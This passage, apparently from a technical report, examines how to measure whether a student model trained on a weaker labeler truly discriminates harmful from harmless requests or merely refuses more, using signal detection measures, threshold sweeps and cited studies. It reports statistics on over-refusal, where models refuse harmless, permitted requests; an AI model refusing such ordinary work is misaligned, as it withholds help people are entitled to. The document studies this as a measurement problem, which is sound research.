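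Ordinary accuracy on a balanced test set has the same flaw. Burns and colleagues balanced the two classes in their language tasks, which is sensible for questions about sentiment or grammar. If experimenters balanced harmful and harmless requests in the same way, a single PGR computed on accuracy would give exactly the four averages above. Bai and colleagues also plotted the unweighted mean of helpfulness and harmlessness accuracy for their reward models, but they showed the two accuracies separately too.

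An average also needs weights, and equal weights are a substantive choice. A's average becomes positive once harm gets more than about 59% of the weight. Someone who thinks a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal may accept that weighting, but they should state it.

Averaging the two ratios with equal weights still gives the two kinds of error unequal weights. Suppose the ceiling model beats the labeler by 15 points on harmful requests and by only 3 points on harmless ones. One extra point on harmless requests then raises the average five times as much as one extra point on harmful requests. These weights depend only on the sizes of the gaps, not on how serious each error is.

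### What to report instead

Several other measures avoid some of these problems. For the example students, they come out as follows:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain in points (harm / helpfulness) | +10 / −14.4 | +10 / +10 | 0 / 0 | +17 / −5 |
| Share of headroom closed (harm / helpfulness) | 0.50 / −0.72 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 | 0.85 / −0.25 |
| Gap ratio on discriminability | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.54 |
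| Gap ratio on area under the frontier | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.76 |

Raw gains are already common in the literature. They need no ceiling model and can't explode, and they have some theory behind them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a lower bound on the student's gain in a regression setting:

$$\text{labeler's error} - \text{student's error} \;\geq\; \text{student's misfit to the labels}$$

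The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labeler's, so experimenters can estimate it without gold labels. The proof assumes squared error, a student that fits the labels as closely as its model class allows, and a model class that contains the truth and is convex (any blend of two models in the class is also in it). A second theorem relaxes some of these assumptions but adds error terms. The bound doesn't apply directly to refusals. For example, Student A disagrees with its labeler on at least 12% of an even mix of requests, yet makes more errors overall than the labeler.

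Raw gains don't show how much improvement was possible. A 2-point gain is disappointing if the ceiling model gained 15 points, but excellent if the ceiling model gained 2.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) keeps some of that information by dividing each gain by the distance to a perfect score. The paper calls this "headroom closed" and uses it to compare skills with different starting levels, since the weaker skill has more room to gain raw points. The measure doesn't need a ceiling model, so the choice of that model's threshold can't distort it. But it assumes a perfect score is attainable, which is doubtful when some requests are ambiguous or some gold labels are wrong. It also becomes unstable when the labeler is nearly perfect.

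*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses another ratio, dividing the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of gold labels by the error of the student. A value above 1 means that the weak labels were more useful than the few gold labels available. This helps someone decide how to train a model, but the ratio leaves out the labeler's own performance, so it can't show whether the student copied or surpassed the labeler.

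None of these measures separates skill from caution. A and D both have a positive gain on harm and a negative one on helpfulness, and only D has a better frontier than the labeler. A gap ratio computed on discriminability (d′), which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests at any threshold, does distinguish them:

$$\frac{d'_{\text{student}} - d'_{\text{labeler}}}{d'_{\text{ceiling}} - d'_{\text{labeler}}}$$

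This version, which appears to be new, gives A and C a value of 0, since neither improved on the labeler's frontier, and gives B and D almost the same value. It doesn't change when the ceiling model becomes more cautious, so all three rows of the earlier table would give identical results. Its drawbacks are that it relies on an assumption about how suspicion is distributed and discards the information about caution, which experimenters must then report separately.

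If experimenters can measure the whole frontier, they can use the area under it instead of relying on one assumed curve. A smaller area is better, so the ratio is the student's reduction in area divided by the ceiling model's. Mallen and colleagues published essentially this ratio for their classifiers, since the area under the ROC curve is one minus the area under the frontier. Applying the ratio to a student's refusals is a proposal.

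Studies that train models on several objectives use a related quantity called hypervolume. With two objectives, it is the area of all the score pairs that a set of models matches or beats. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) trains models to maximize it. In one of its three comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, no method's results were better than another's throughout. An area would still rank such methods, so it can hide that one student is better when over-refusal is low and another when it is high.

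Both threshold-free ratios can still become very large if the labeler and the ceiling model have nearly the same frontier. Ratios computed on different scales also aren't interchangeable. Student B recovers 0.67 of the gap in error rates, 0.55 in d′ and 0.77 in area. A study should therefore name the scale it used and publish both error rates for the labeler, the student and the ceiling model, because readers can compute most of the other measures from those six numbers.

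## Telling better discrimination from a greater willingness to refuse

A student that refuses more harmful requests than its labeler may have become better at recognizing them, or it may just refuse more readily. Signal detection theory gives a separate number for each. Psychologists use the theory for tasks in which people must use uncertain evidence to tell apart two kinds of stimulus, such as previously seen and new faces. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

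### From two refusal rates to d′ and c

The theory uses the suspicion score and refusal threshold described earlier. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some harmless requests look harmful and some harmful ones look innocent. In the basic version, the two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width.

Nobody observes these scores, so the calculation works backward from two refusal rates. Let *H* be the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. If the labeler refuses 80% of harmful requests, its threshold must lie 0.84 standard deviations below their average score. If it refuses 20% of harmless requests, the threshold must lie 0.84 above their average.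 The two averages are therefore 1.68 standard deviations apart. This distance is the discriminability, d′:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A *c* of 0 means the two error rates are equal. A negative *c* means a lower threshold for refusing, so the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

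| Model | Refuses harmful / harmless | d′ | c | Compared with the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 80% / 20% | 1.68 | 0 | |
| Student A | 90% / 34.4% | 1.68 | −0.44 | Shift |
| Student B | 90% / 10% | 2.56 | 0 | Improve, same threshold |
| Student C | 80% / 20% | 1.68 | 0 | Copy, as far as totals can tell |
| Student D | 97% / 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 | Improve and shift |
| Ceiling model | 95% / 5% | 3.29 | 0 | Improve, same threshold |

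The earlier gap ratios on discriminability come from these d′ values. B's 0.55, for example, is (2.56 − 1.68) / (3.29 − 1.68).

Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, which predict a model's H and F at a threshold nobody has tried. The earlier result that B would match D at a lower threshold came from these equations.

When the labeler is not neutral, "the same threshold" can mean the same *c* or the same β. *c* is the threshold's distance from the neutral point. β is how common the threshold score is among harmful requests divided by how common it is among harmless ones, and ln β = d′ × *c*. In the earlier example of inherited caution, the student kept the labeler's *c* and refused 96% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. If it had kept the labeler's β instead, it would have refused about 94% and 16%. A study that reports inherited caution should therefore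 say which measure it used.

A change in *c* alone can raise a headline score. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports steering the internal activity of a model that rates building damage from images. Macro-F1, a score averaged over the rating categories, rose by 0.174, but the model's discrimination did not improve. Of the 65 test cases, 37 belonged in the category Red, which the unsteered model rarely used, so answering "Red" more often was bound to catch more of them. Moving the threshold on the unsteered model's scores produced a comparable change.

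### Refusal rates of 0% or 100%

The *z* of 0% or 100% is infinite, so a model that refuses every harmful request in a test has no finite d′. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared two common remedies in simulations. One changes only the extreme rates, by 1/(2N), where N is the number of requests. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to every count, whether or not the rate is extreme:

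$$H = \frac{\text{harmful requests refused} + 0.5}{\text{harmful requests} + 1}$$

and likewise for *F*.

The correction keeps d′ finite but makes its maximum depend on the size of the test. With the log-linear rule, a model that makes no mistakes has a d′ of 3.57 if it is tested on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and about 6.0 if it is tested on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. The d′ values of models that make few mistakes are therefore comparable only if the models were tested on the same number of harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones.

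A change of threshold can also look like worse discrimination when the hit rate or false alarm rate is already near 0% or 100%. When *FearCaut-Qwen* steered the model in the opposite direction, the model stopped predicting Red altogether. *c* rose by 0.814 and d′ fell by 1.628, exactly twice as much. The formulas give that ratio only if the false alarm rate stayed the same, probably because it was already at or near zero. Raising the threshold could then reduce only the hit rate, which lowered d′. A test of refusals needs enough difficult requests to keep both rates away from 0% and 100%.

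### System prompts mostly change c

Gupta and Tanwisuth used d′ and *c* to measure how system prompts affect refusals. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence, and included prompts at three levels of clarity. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones stated when it applied, and the clearest ones added a default action for uncertain cases. They computed d′ and *c* for 13 models under each combination of family and clarity.

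The reported effect sizes are partial eta squared values. Each is the variation that a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains, so the values in a column don't add up to 1.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The models differed greatly on both measures, while the prompts mainly changed *c*. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, which is about average for these conditions, a model would refuse about 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with the refusal prompts, compared with about 74% and 4% with the answering prompts.

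Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse. Average *c* fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a default action. The corresponding d′ values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Prompt family had a small effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 for the answering prompts, 2.28 for the clarifying ones and 2.25 for the evidence ones. Some of this difference may arise because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only explicit refusals, so a model that responded to a harmful request with a question scored a miss. This counting rule probably also helps explain why average *c* was positive for both the refusing and the answering prompts.

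The newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, while ten open-weight models answered all 850. When the team restricted every model to the same 28 requests, 20 safe and 8 unsafe, prompt family still had a larger effect on *c* (0.215) than on d′ (0.060), so the main finding doesn't depend on the unequal samples.

Individual d′ values are much less certain. If a model with the labeler's error rates were tested on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, the 95% margin of error on its d′ would be about 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the full set. The estimates of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 are therefore weak evidence that Gemini is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

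The experiment didn't involve students or labelers, but the difference in *c* it found between refusing and answering prompts, about 0.25, is more than half of student A's shift of 0.44. If the labeler and the student run under different system prompts, a study could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

### A logistic version

In *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) derive a similar pair of measures from statistical physics, as part of a theory of how refusal behavior transfers from one model to another. They treat answering and refusing as two states of a system. The probability of each state depends on a general tendency to refuse and on how strongly the type of request affects the response.

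They write *S* for the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *R* for the share of harmless requests that it answers. The logit of a rate is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[u/(1 − u)]. Discrimination is then

$$\text{logit}(R) + \text{logit}(S) = K$$

and the lean toward refusal is logit(S) − logit(R), which is positive for a cautious model.

*K* is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a model's odds of refusing a harmful request and its odds of refusing a harmless one. The labeler's odds are 4 to 1 on a harmful request and 1 to 4 on a harmless one, a ratio of 16, so its *K* is 2.77. *K* is 2.84 for A, 4.39 for B, 4.57 for D and 5.89 for the ceiling model. The lean is 0 for the labeler and B, 1.55 for A and 2.38 for D. These results agree closely with the d′ analysis, except that A now appears very slightly better than the labeler.

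The two versions disagree more at extreme thresholds. To comply with only 1% of harmful requests, the labeler would have to refuse about 74% of harmless ones if suspicion follows normal distributions, and about 86% under the logistic formula. Conclusions about very cautious models therefore depend on the assumed curve.

If *K* measures discrimination, it should stay constant as a model's refusal threshold changes. Du and colleagues tested this on published curves from *Refusal Tokens*, in which Jain and colleagues had varied the refusal threshold of a Llama 3 8B model. Across 12 thresholds, the model refused between 8% and 63% of answerable requests, while *K* stayed between 3.21 and 3.77 (mean 3.47, standard deviation 0.16).

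The fit is good, but it doesn't favor the logistic version over the normal one. The same 12 points give an average d′ of 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which is nearly as small relative to the average as the logistic version's. Nine of the points also lie between 27% and 38% over-refusal, so most of the data cover a short stretch of the curve.

*K* was less stable in a second model, whose training data also included contrast examples, meaning acceptable requests that resemble ones a model should refuse. Its average *K* was higher, at 4.47, as one would expect if the examples taught it to tell the two apart, but *K* ranged from 3.31 at the most cautious threshold to 4.93 near the middle. Du and colleagues describe *K* as approximately stable in both models. In the second, however, the range is as wide as the difference between the labeler and student B, so a change of threshold alone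 could look like a large improvement.

### A related measure for factual questions

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for factual questions, where a model should decline when it would otherwise answer incorrectly. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it incorrectly. To estimate the index, the researchers let the model refuse questions in a first pass, then make it answer those questions in a second pass to see whether it would have been wrong. The calculation assumes that two correlated normal variables underlie the refusals and the errors.

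Like d′, the index should stay the same when a model simply becomes more cautious. Across four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees, the index's standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean in five models, compared with 39% for the refusal rate. The index varied more in Gemma 3 12B, at 23%.

Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals. One difference is that the factual questions a model should decline depend on which ones it can answer correctly, so they would differ between a student and its labeler. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, and gold labels replace the second pass.

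### When suspicion varies more for one kind of request

The basic formulas assume that suspicion scores vary equally among harmful and harmless requests. Researchers who have refusal rates at several thresholds can check this by plotting z(H) against z(F). Equal variances give a straight line with a slope of 1, and greater variation among harmful requests gives a lower slope. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applied this kind of check to individual listeners. Data from one of its two example participants met the assumption, while data from the other clearly violated it.

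Language models often seem to violate the equal-variance assumption. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well the probabilities three small models gave their answers to factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. The slopes were below 1, the value expected with equal variances, in all 42 conditions, and ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 at the standard temperature setting. The two models with instruction training were further from equal variances than the one without it. These scores concern correctness, not harm, but Du and colleagues' refusal data show a similar pattern for the model trained on contrast examples. A straight line through the z-scores has a slope of about 0.65 for that model, compared with about 0.9 for their first model.

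The conclusion about student A would change if the labeler's frontier had a slope of 0.65 and passed through its operating point, where it refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. If the labeler lowered its threshold until it refused 34.4% of harmless requests, as A does, it would refuse 87% of harmful ones. A refuses 90%, so its frontier would be slightly better than the labeler's, even though their d′ values are equal. With a slope of 1/0.65, the labeler would refuse 93.5% of harmful requests, and A's frontier would be worse.

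Unequal variances can also create a false improvement. If the same labeler raised its threshold until it refused only 5% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 63% of harmful ones, and its d′ would rise from 1.68 to 1.96. A student that differed from the labeler only in having this higher threshold would appear to recover 17% of the gap between the labeler and the ceiling model.

The error can be severe when discrimination is weak. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes an observer who can detect a signal but whose d′ falls to 0 if the observer reports signals readily enough. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias from unequal variances. If the slope *s* is known, a corrected measure avoids it:

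$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[z(H) - s\,z(F)]$$

This problem affects the other example students less. B makes fewer errors of both kinds than the labeler, so no downward-sloping frontier can pass through both. D's over-refusal rate is only 5 points above the labeler's, so the shape of the curve matters little. The labeler's slope would have to exceed 6 for a change of threshold to reach D. The further apart two models' thresholds are, the more a comparison of their d′ values depends on the assumed curve.

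Replacing d′ with a simpler score doesn't avoid the assumption. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* points out that every accuracy measure based on one operating point implies some curve along which accuracy is constant. For percent correct on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, that curve is a straight line on which refusing one more percentage point of harmful requests means refusing one more percentage point of harmless ones. This is why A scores below the labeler on percent correct even though their d′ is equal.

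### Easy requests and uneven topics

d′ describes a model's performance on a particular set of requests. Suppose experimenters double the labeler's test by adding equally many blatant requests of each kind, and the labeler refuses 99% of the new harmful ones and 1% of the new harmless ones. Its overall rates become 89.5% and 10.5%, and its d′ jumps from 1.68 to 2.51, almost as high as B's. The labeler hasn't changed.

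*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) found a similar dependence on difficulty in a different task. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then received each request in a fresh conversation. Over all requests, the models' d′ ranged from 2.40 to 3.51. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on requests it almost always answered, and only 0.51 on those it usually answered but sometimes refused.

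An overall d′ can also hide large differences between topics. Suppose half of the requests concern weapons and half concern medicine, and a student has B's d′ of 2.56 within each topic. On weapons it is very cautious, with a *c* of −1, and refuses 99% of harmful requests and 39% of harmless ones. On medicine it is very permissive, with a *c* of +1, and refuses 61% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Across both topics, it refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Those are the labeler's rates, so a study that pooled the topics would classify this student as a copy, even though it has a better frontier in both topics and adjusting each topic's threshold separately would turn it into B.

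Gondil's results suggest that topics do differ this much and that the difficult ones vary between models. The two Claude models predicted their own refusals on hate speech with 99% to 100% accuracy, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2. On weapons, all four models had accuracies between 86% and 92%. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ and *c* within each topic when they have enough requests, and look closely at any student whose pooled d′ is lower than its d′ in most topics.

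### What one operating point cannot show

Signal detection theory converts the two rates at one operating point into two numbers, one for discrimination and one for willingness to refuse. The calculation works even when the theory's assumptions are wrong, so it can't be used to test them. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that the curves they drew for their models have this limitation. They derived the shape of the curves from equal-variance theory and didn't measure it by moving a threshold.

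Gupta and Tanwisuth note that they measured how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. A high d′ doesn't establish what a model recognizes, because a student might represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Its refusals would then understate what it had learned. If a study uses one minus the harmful compliance rate as *H*, d′ is ambiguous in a related way, because it also rises when the model learns to respond safely without refusing.

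A model may not be able to reach the calculated frontier in practice. Cacioli tried two interventions that one might expect to move only the threshold. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, shifted *c* but also changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. A system prompt that urged caution moved *c* by only 0.01 to 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. So although the formulas predict that D could match B with a higher threshold, instructing D to refuse less might not achieve this.

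## Sweeping the threshold and comparing whole curves

Calculating d′ from one operating point requires assuming the shape of the curve through that point, whereas a threshold sweep measures the curve. Experimenters give the labeler, the student and the ceiling model the same gold-labeled requests, move each model's threshold in steps, and record both error rates at every step. They can then compare the models at the same over-refusal rate, even if training left one much more cautious than another.

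### Ways to move the threshold

A classifier that gives each request a harm score is the easiest model to sweep. Experimenters score every request once, then calculate both error rates at as many cutoffs as they like. They can also sweep a reward model if they have it score a refusal and an answer to each request, then use the difference as the suspicion score. Changing the cutoff doesn't change how the requests are ranked, so this method moves only the threshold.

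A model that writes answers doesn't come with such a score. Experimenters can make it more or less cautious in several ways, but most of them can also change how well it tells requests apart.

| Method | What experimenters vary | Does it move only the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Score cutoff | Cutoff on a classifier's or reward model's score | Yes |
| Refusal token | Cutoff on the probability of a refusal marker | Nearly, but part of the curve may be out of reach |
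| Steering | Strength of a push on the model's internal activity | No, strong steering weakens discrimination |
| System prompt | Wording of the standing instruction | Mostly, but in coarse and uneven steps |
| Retraining | Mix of refusals and helpful answers in the training data | Sometimes, depending on what kind of data changes |

Sweeping the score of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, is a shortcut that may not show how well the model itself refuses harmful requests. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used probes in a system that overrides a model's response when the probe strongly disagrees with it. Raising the refusal threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 reduced refusals of harmful requests in one benchmark by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an area under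 the ROC curve of at least 0.98, but the unaided models refused only 50% to 81% of the harmful requests in each benchmark.

That gap is a reason not to use probes here. The probes learned from 1,188 correctly labeled prompts, so they could use distinctions that the models' own refusals didn't reflect. If experimenters attached a probe trained on gold labels to a student, the curve would partly measure what the probe learned from those labels, not only what the student learned from the labeler.

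### The refusal-token experiment

Jain and colleagues built a threshold into a model that writes answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 examples of refusals. Each refusal in the training data began with a refusal marker, and every other response began with a response marker. The fine-tuned model predicts one of the two markers before it writes anything else, and the probability of the refusal marker serves as a suspicion score. The experimenters insert the refusal marker whenever its probability exceeds a chosen threshold *T* between 0 and 1. The model then usually writes a response that matches the marker.

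They tested the model on CoCoNot, which has 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar requests that it should answer. Lowering *T* raised the refusal rate on both groups. Only some of the 1,000 requests are unsafe. Others are incomplete, can't be answered, need abilities the model lacks, or ask for its personal opinions, so the curve describes refusals in general more than safety.

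Adding about 1,000 contrast examples, which are answerable requests that resemble ones to decline, cut over-refusal at the default setting from 32.9% to 13.3%. Refusals of unsafe requests stayed at 99.5%, but refusals of incomplete requests fell from 96.4% to 90.7%. Sweeping the token's threshold also gave a better frontier with the contrast examples than with the same training data without them.

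The marker doesn't fully control the response. At the default setting, 46 of the 323 responses that began with the response marker were still refusals. Some over-refusal therefore remains even at a threshold that never triggers the refusal marker. In a separate experiment on questions about recent events, over-refusal was at least about 35% at every threshold. If a student and its labeler have different minimum over-refusal rates, experimenters can compare them only at rates that both curves reach.

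A single threshold may also miss the best trade-off. The team trained another version with a separate refusal marker for each of five categories, then lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the two categories with the weakest refusals. Refusals in those two rose by 5 and 8 points, while over-refusal rose from 11.6% to 11.9%. With the single marker set to the same threshold, over-refusal was 22.8%.

To use this method in a weak-to-strong study, experimenters would add markers to the training data of all three models. The student's markers would follow the labeler's judgments, and the ceiling model's would follow gold labels. Giving the marker only to the student would make the comparison unfair, because the marker improves refusals even without a sweep. In the experiment with contrast data, it raised the F1 score, which combines missed refusals and needless ones, from 0.918 to 0.940.

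### Steering and system prompts

Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity while it responds. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of requests the model can't fulfill. They steered three models, and all 11 directions gave similar trade-offs between correct refusals and over-refusals. An experimenter's choice of direction therefore doesn't matter much.

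The steering strength matters more. With a direction derived from XSTest, Gemma 2 9B refused 96% of harmful prompts and 24% of harmless ones at a strength of 10. At a strength of 30, it refused 95% and 65%. If steering had moved only the threshold, refusals of harmful prompts should have risen above 99%. The test had only 100 prompts of each kind, but the rates reported for the other ten directions also imply that d′ was lower at 30 than at 10. A sweep that relies on strong steering will therefore make a model's frontier look worse than it is.

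System prompts are easier to use, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's earlier experiment suggests that they mostly change *c*. But experimenters can't use a prompt to set a chosen refusal rate, and in Cacioli's tests a prompt that urged caution also reduced sensitivity. A few prompts can provide a rough check on a curve traced by another method.

### Retraining with a different mix of data

Experimenters can also train several copies of a model with different shares of refusals in the data. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) did this in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* with five models that handle Arabic, using refusal shares from 5% to 30%. They tested the trained models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. The table gives the over-refusal rate, then the refusal rate on harmful prompts, with the implied d′ in parentheses.

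| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | Largest share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% / 74.7% (1.23) | 8.6% / 79.0% (2.17) | 14.9% / 88.2% (2.23) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% (1.91) | 18.8% / 92.0% (2.29) | 30.6% / 96.0% (2.26) |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% (2.08) | 26.1% / 93.5% (2.15) | 35.9% / 95.5% (2.05) |

Once a model had received this training, changing the share of refusals barely affected its d′, so the share worked much like a threshold. The training itself greatly improved Fanar's discrimination and moderately improved Qwen's. Llama, like student A, became more cautious while its d′ barely changed. Zbib and colleagues caution that the number of examples and the amount of training also varied between runs, so the share of refusals may not explain every difference.

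Changing the kind of examples can move the frontier much more. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training on refusals alone reduced unsafe responses on broader safety benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. A lower threshold for refusing could account for all of the safety gain.

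They then added pairs of requests on the same political subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On similar pairs held back for testing, over-refusal fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. If suspicion follows normal distributions of equal width, raising the threshold enough to reach 4.2% over-refusal would have cut refusal of harmful requests to about 54%. The pairs therefore made the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

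A sweep by retraining should vary only the proportions of each type of example, keeping the types themselves and the amount of training constant. A student's labels must still come from the labeler, since extra gold labels would teach the student distinctions that the labeler didn't supply. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every point on the curve needs its own training run, and each run adds its own random variation.

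### Comparing two curves

Dominance is the simplest comparison. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on at least one. Student B dominates the labeler, and we can tell this without assuming anything about the curve. But in many comparisons, including D's, neither point dominates. For each of their five models, Zbib and colleagues picked a version that refused about 90% or more of harmful prompts. For Fanar and ALLaM, this version dominated the original model. For the other three, refusals of harmful prompts and over-refusal both rose.

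*Matched-rate comparisons* settle such cases by fixing over-refusal and comparing harmful compliance. At the labeler's 20% over-refusal, the fitted curves put D at about 96% refusal of harmful requests and A at 80%, the same as the labeler. D has therefore reduced harmful compliance from 20% to about 4%, and A has gained nothing. The size of the gain depends on the rate at which experimenters match the models:

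| Harmful compliance | Labeler and A | B and D | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 5% over-refusal | 48% | 18% | 5% |
| At 20% over-refusal | 20% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Average from 5% to 20% | 31% | 9% | 2% |

Since the gap is 30 points at one rate and 16 at the other, experimenters should choose the rates before they see the results.

A cap on over-refusal is a looser version of the same idea. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares methods by how many harmful requests they make a model refuse, and marks a method as unfit for deployment if it causes more than 10% over-refusal. Methods with 1% and 10% over-refusal both pass, so the comparison still favors the more cautious one. The paper also reports each method at a single strength, so a method that exceeds the cap might have met it at a gentler setting.

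The last row of the table uses the *area under the relevant part of the curve*, divided by the width of that part to give an average. This range leaves out thresholds at which a model would refuse most harmless requests, since hardly anyone would deploy such a model. The average summarizes many thresholds but still depends on the chosen range. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) similarly varies the overall strength of each steering method and compares the resulting fronts for toxicity and general ability, so that a favorable choice of strength does not decide the result.

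*Hypervolume*, the area of the plot that the tested points match or beat, can rise simply because a model is tested at more thresholds. The labeler's single point gives it a hypervolume of 64% of the plot. Testing the same model at 10% and 34.4% over-refusal as well raises this to 77%, and a very fine sweep would raise it to 88%. That is more than the 81% for B's single point, even though B has the better frontier. Experimenters should therefore sweep every model equally finely before they compare hypervolumes.

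### When the curves cross

If the student's curve crosses the labeler's, a single verdict of "better" or "worse" would mislead. Suppose the labeler's frontier is the usual one, and the student has the same operating point but a slope of 0.65, as in the earlier example of unequal variances. At 5% over-refusal, the student refuses 63% of harmful requests and the labeler 52%. At 34.4%, the student refuses 87% and the labeler 90%. Experimenters should report that the student is better below 20% over-refusal and worse above it. Whether training improved the trade-off depends on how many needless refusals a developer would accept.

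An apparent crossing can come from a handful of prompts. For each model, Zbib and colleagues looked for the version with the lowest over-refusal that met a given target for refusing harmful prompts. ALLaM did better than Qwen2.5-7B at a 90% target, with 16.5% over-refusal against 18.6%, but looked much worse at a 95% target, with 39.9% against 27.3%. Another version of ALLaM had only 24.3% over-refusal and refused 94.8% of harmful prompts, missing the 95% target by three of the 1,254 prompts. Interpolating between tested points and giving a confidence interval would have shown how little evidence there was for the reversal.

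### Why the labeler needs its own sweep

A study that sweeps the student but tests the labeler at only one threshold can mistake a shift for an improvement. Without the labeler's curve, the only other operating points that experimenters can be sure it could reach are those that come from mixing its behavior at random with a fixed response. Suppose they refuse 18% of all requests at random and let the labeler handle the rest. Over-refusal rises to 34.4%, the same as A's:

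$$0.18 \times 100\% + 0.82 \times 20\% = 34.4\%$$

Refusal of harmful requests rises only to 83.6%:

$$0.18 \times 100\% + 0.82 \times 80\% = 83.6\%$$

The labeler could have matched A exactly by lowering its threshold, although A's 90% refusal rate on harmful requests makes it look 6.4 points better than the labeler. Lowering the threshold makes the labeler also refuse the most suspicious of the requests it would otherwise have answered, whereas random refusals affect harmful and harmless requests alike.

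The mistake also distorts comparisons of the area under the frontier. The labeler's area is 0.20 with random mixing but 0.117 with its true frontier. Comparing A's full sweep with the labeler's mixing line would therefore make A appear to reduce the area by 0.083, almost the same as B's real improvement.

Random mixing is still a useful minimum standard. A student that can't beat the line between two of the labeler's operating points hasn't improved on the labeler in that range. The same check applies to other methods that claim a better trade-off. *OPIUM* (2026) introduces a steering method meant to block more attacks without causing needless refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 61.3% and lowered the success rate of attacks from 32.5% to 27.5%, so it beat the unsteered model on both measures.

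The result was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B. OPIUM had 41.0% compliance and 20.3% attack success, between the unsteered model (43.7% and 25.3%) and the same model steered with an ordinary refusal direction (39.0% and 15.3%). Randomly sending 57% of requests to that steered model and the rest to the unsteered one would give the same compliance as OPIUM and slightly lower attack success, at 19.6%.

### A frontier across models is not a threshold curve

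Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models using more than 7 million responses, but each model contributes only one point to the comparison. They found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and concluded that how often a model refuses harmless requests gives essentially no information about how often it complies with harmful ones.

That doesn't mean a developer can reduce one error in a given model without increasing the other. Differences in caution between models push the correlation down, because a more cautious model has more over-refusal and less harmful compliance. Differences in discrimination push it up, because a model that discriminates better has less of both. These two effects could cancel out and produce a correlation near zero. Among the four models plotted earlier, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Llama-3-8B have opposite strengths, while Qwen-2.5-7B does much better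 than Airavata-7B on both errors. With only 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

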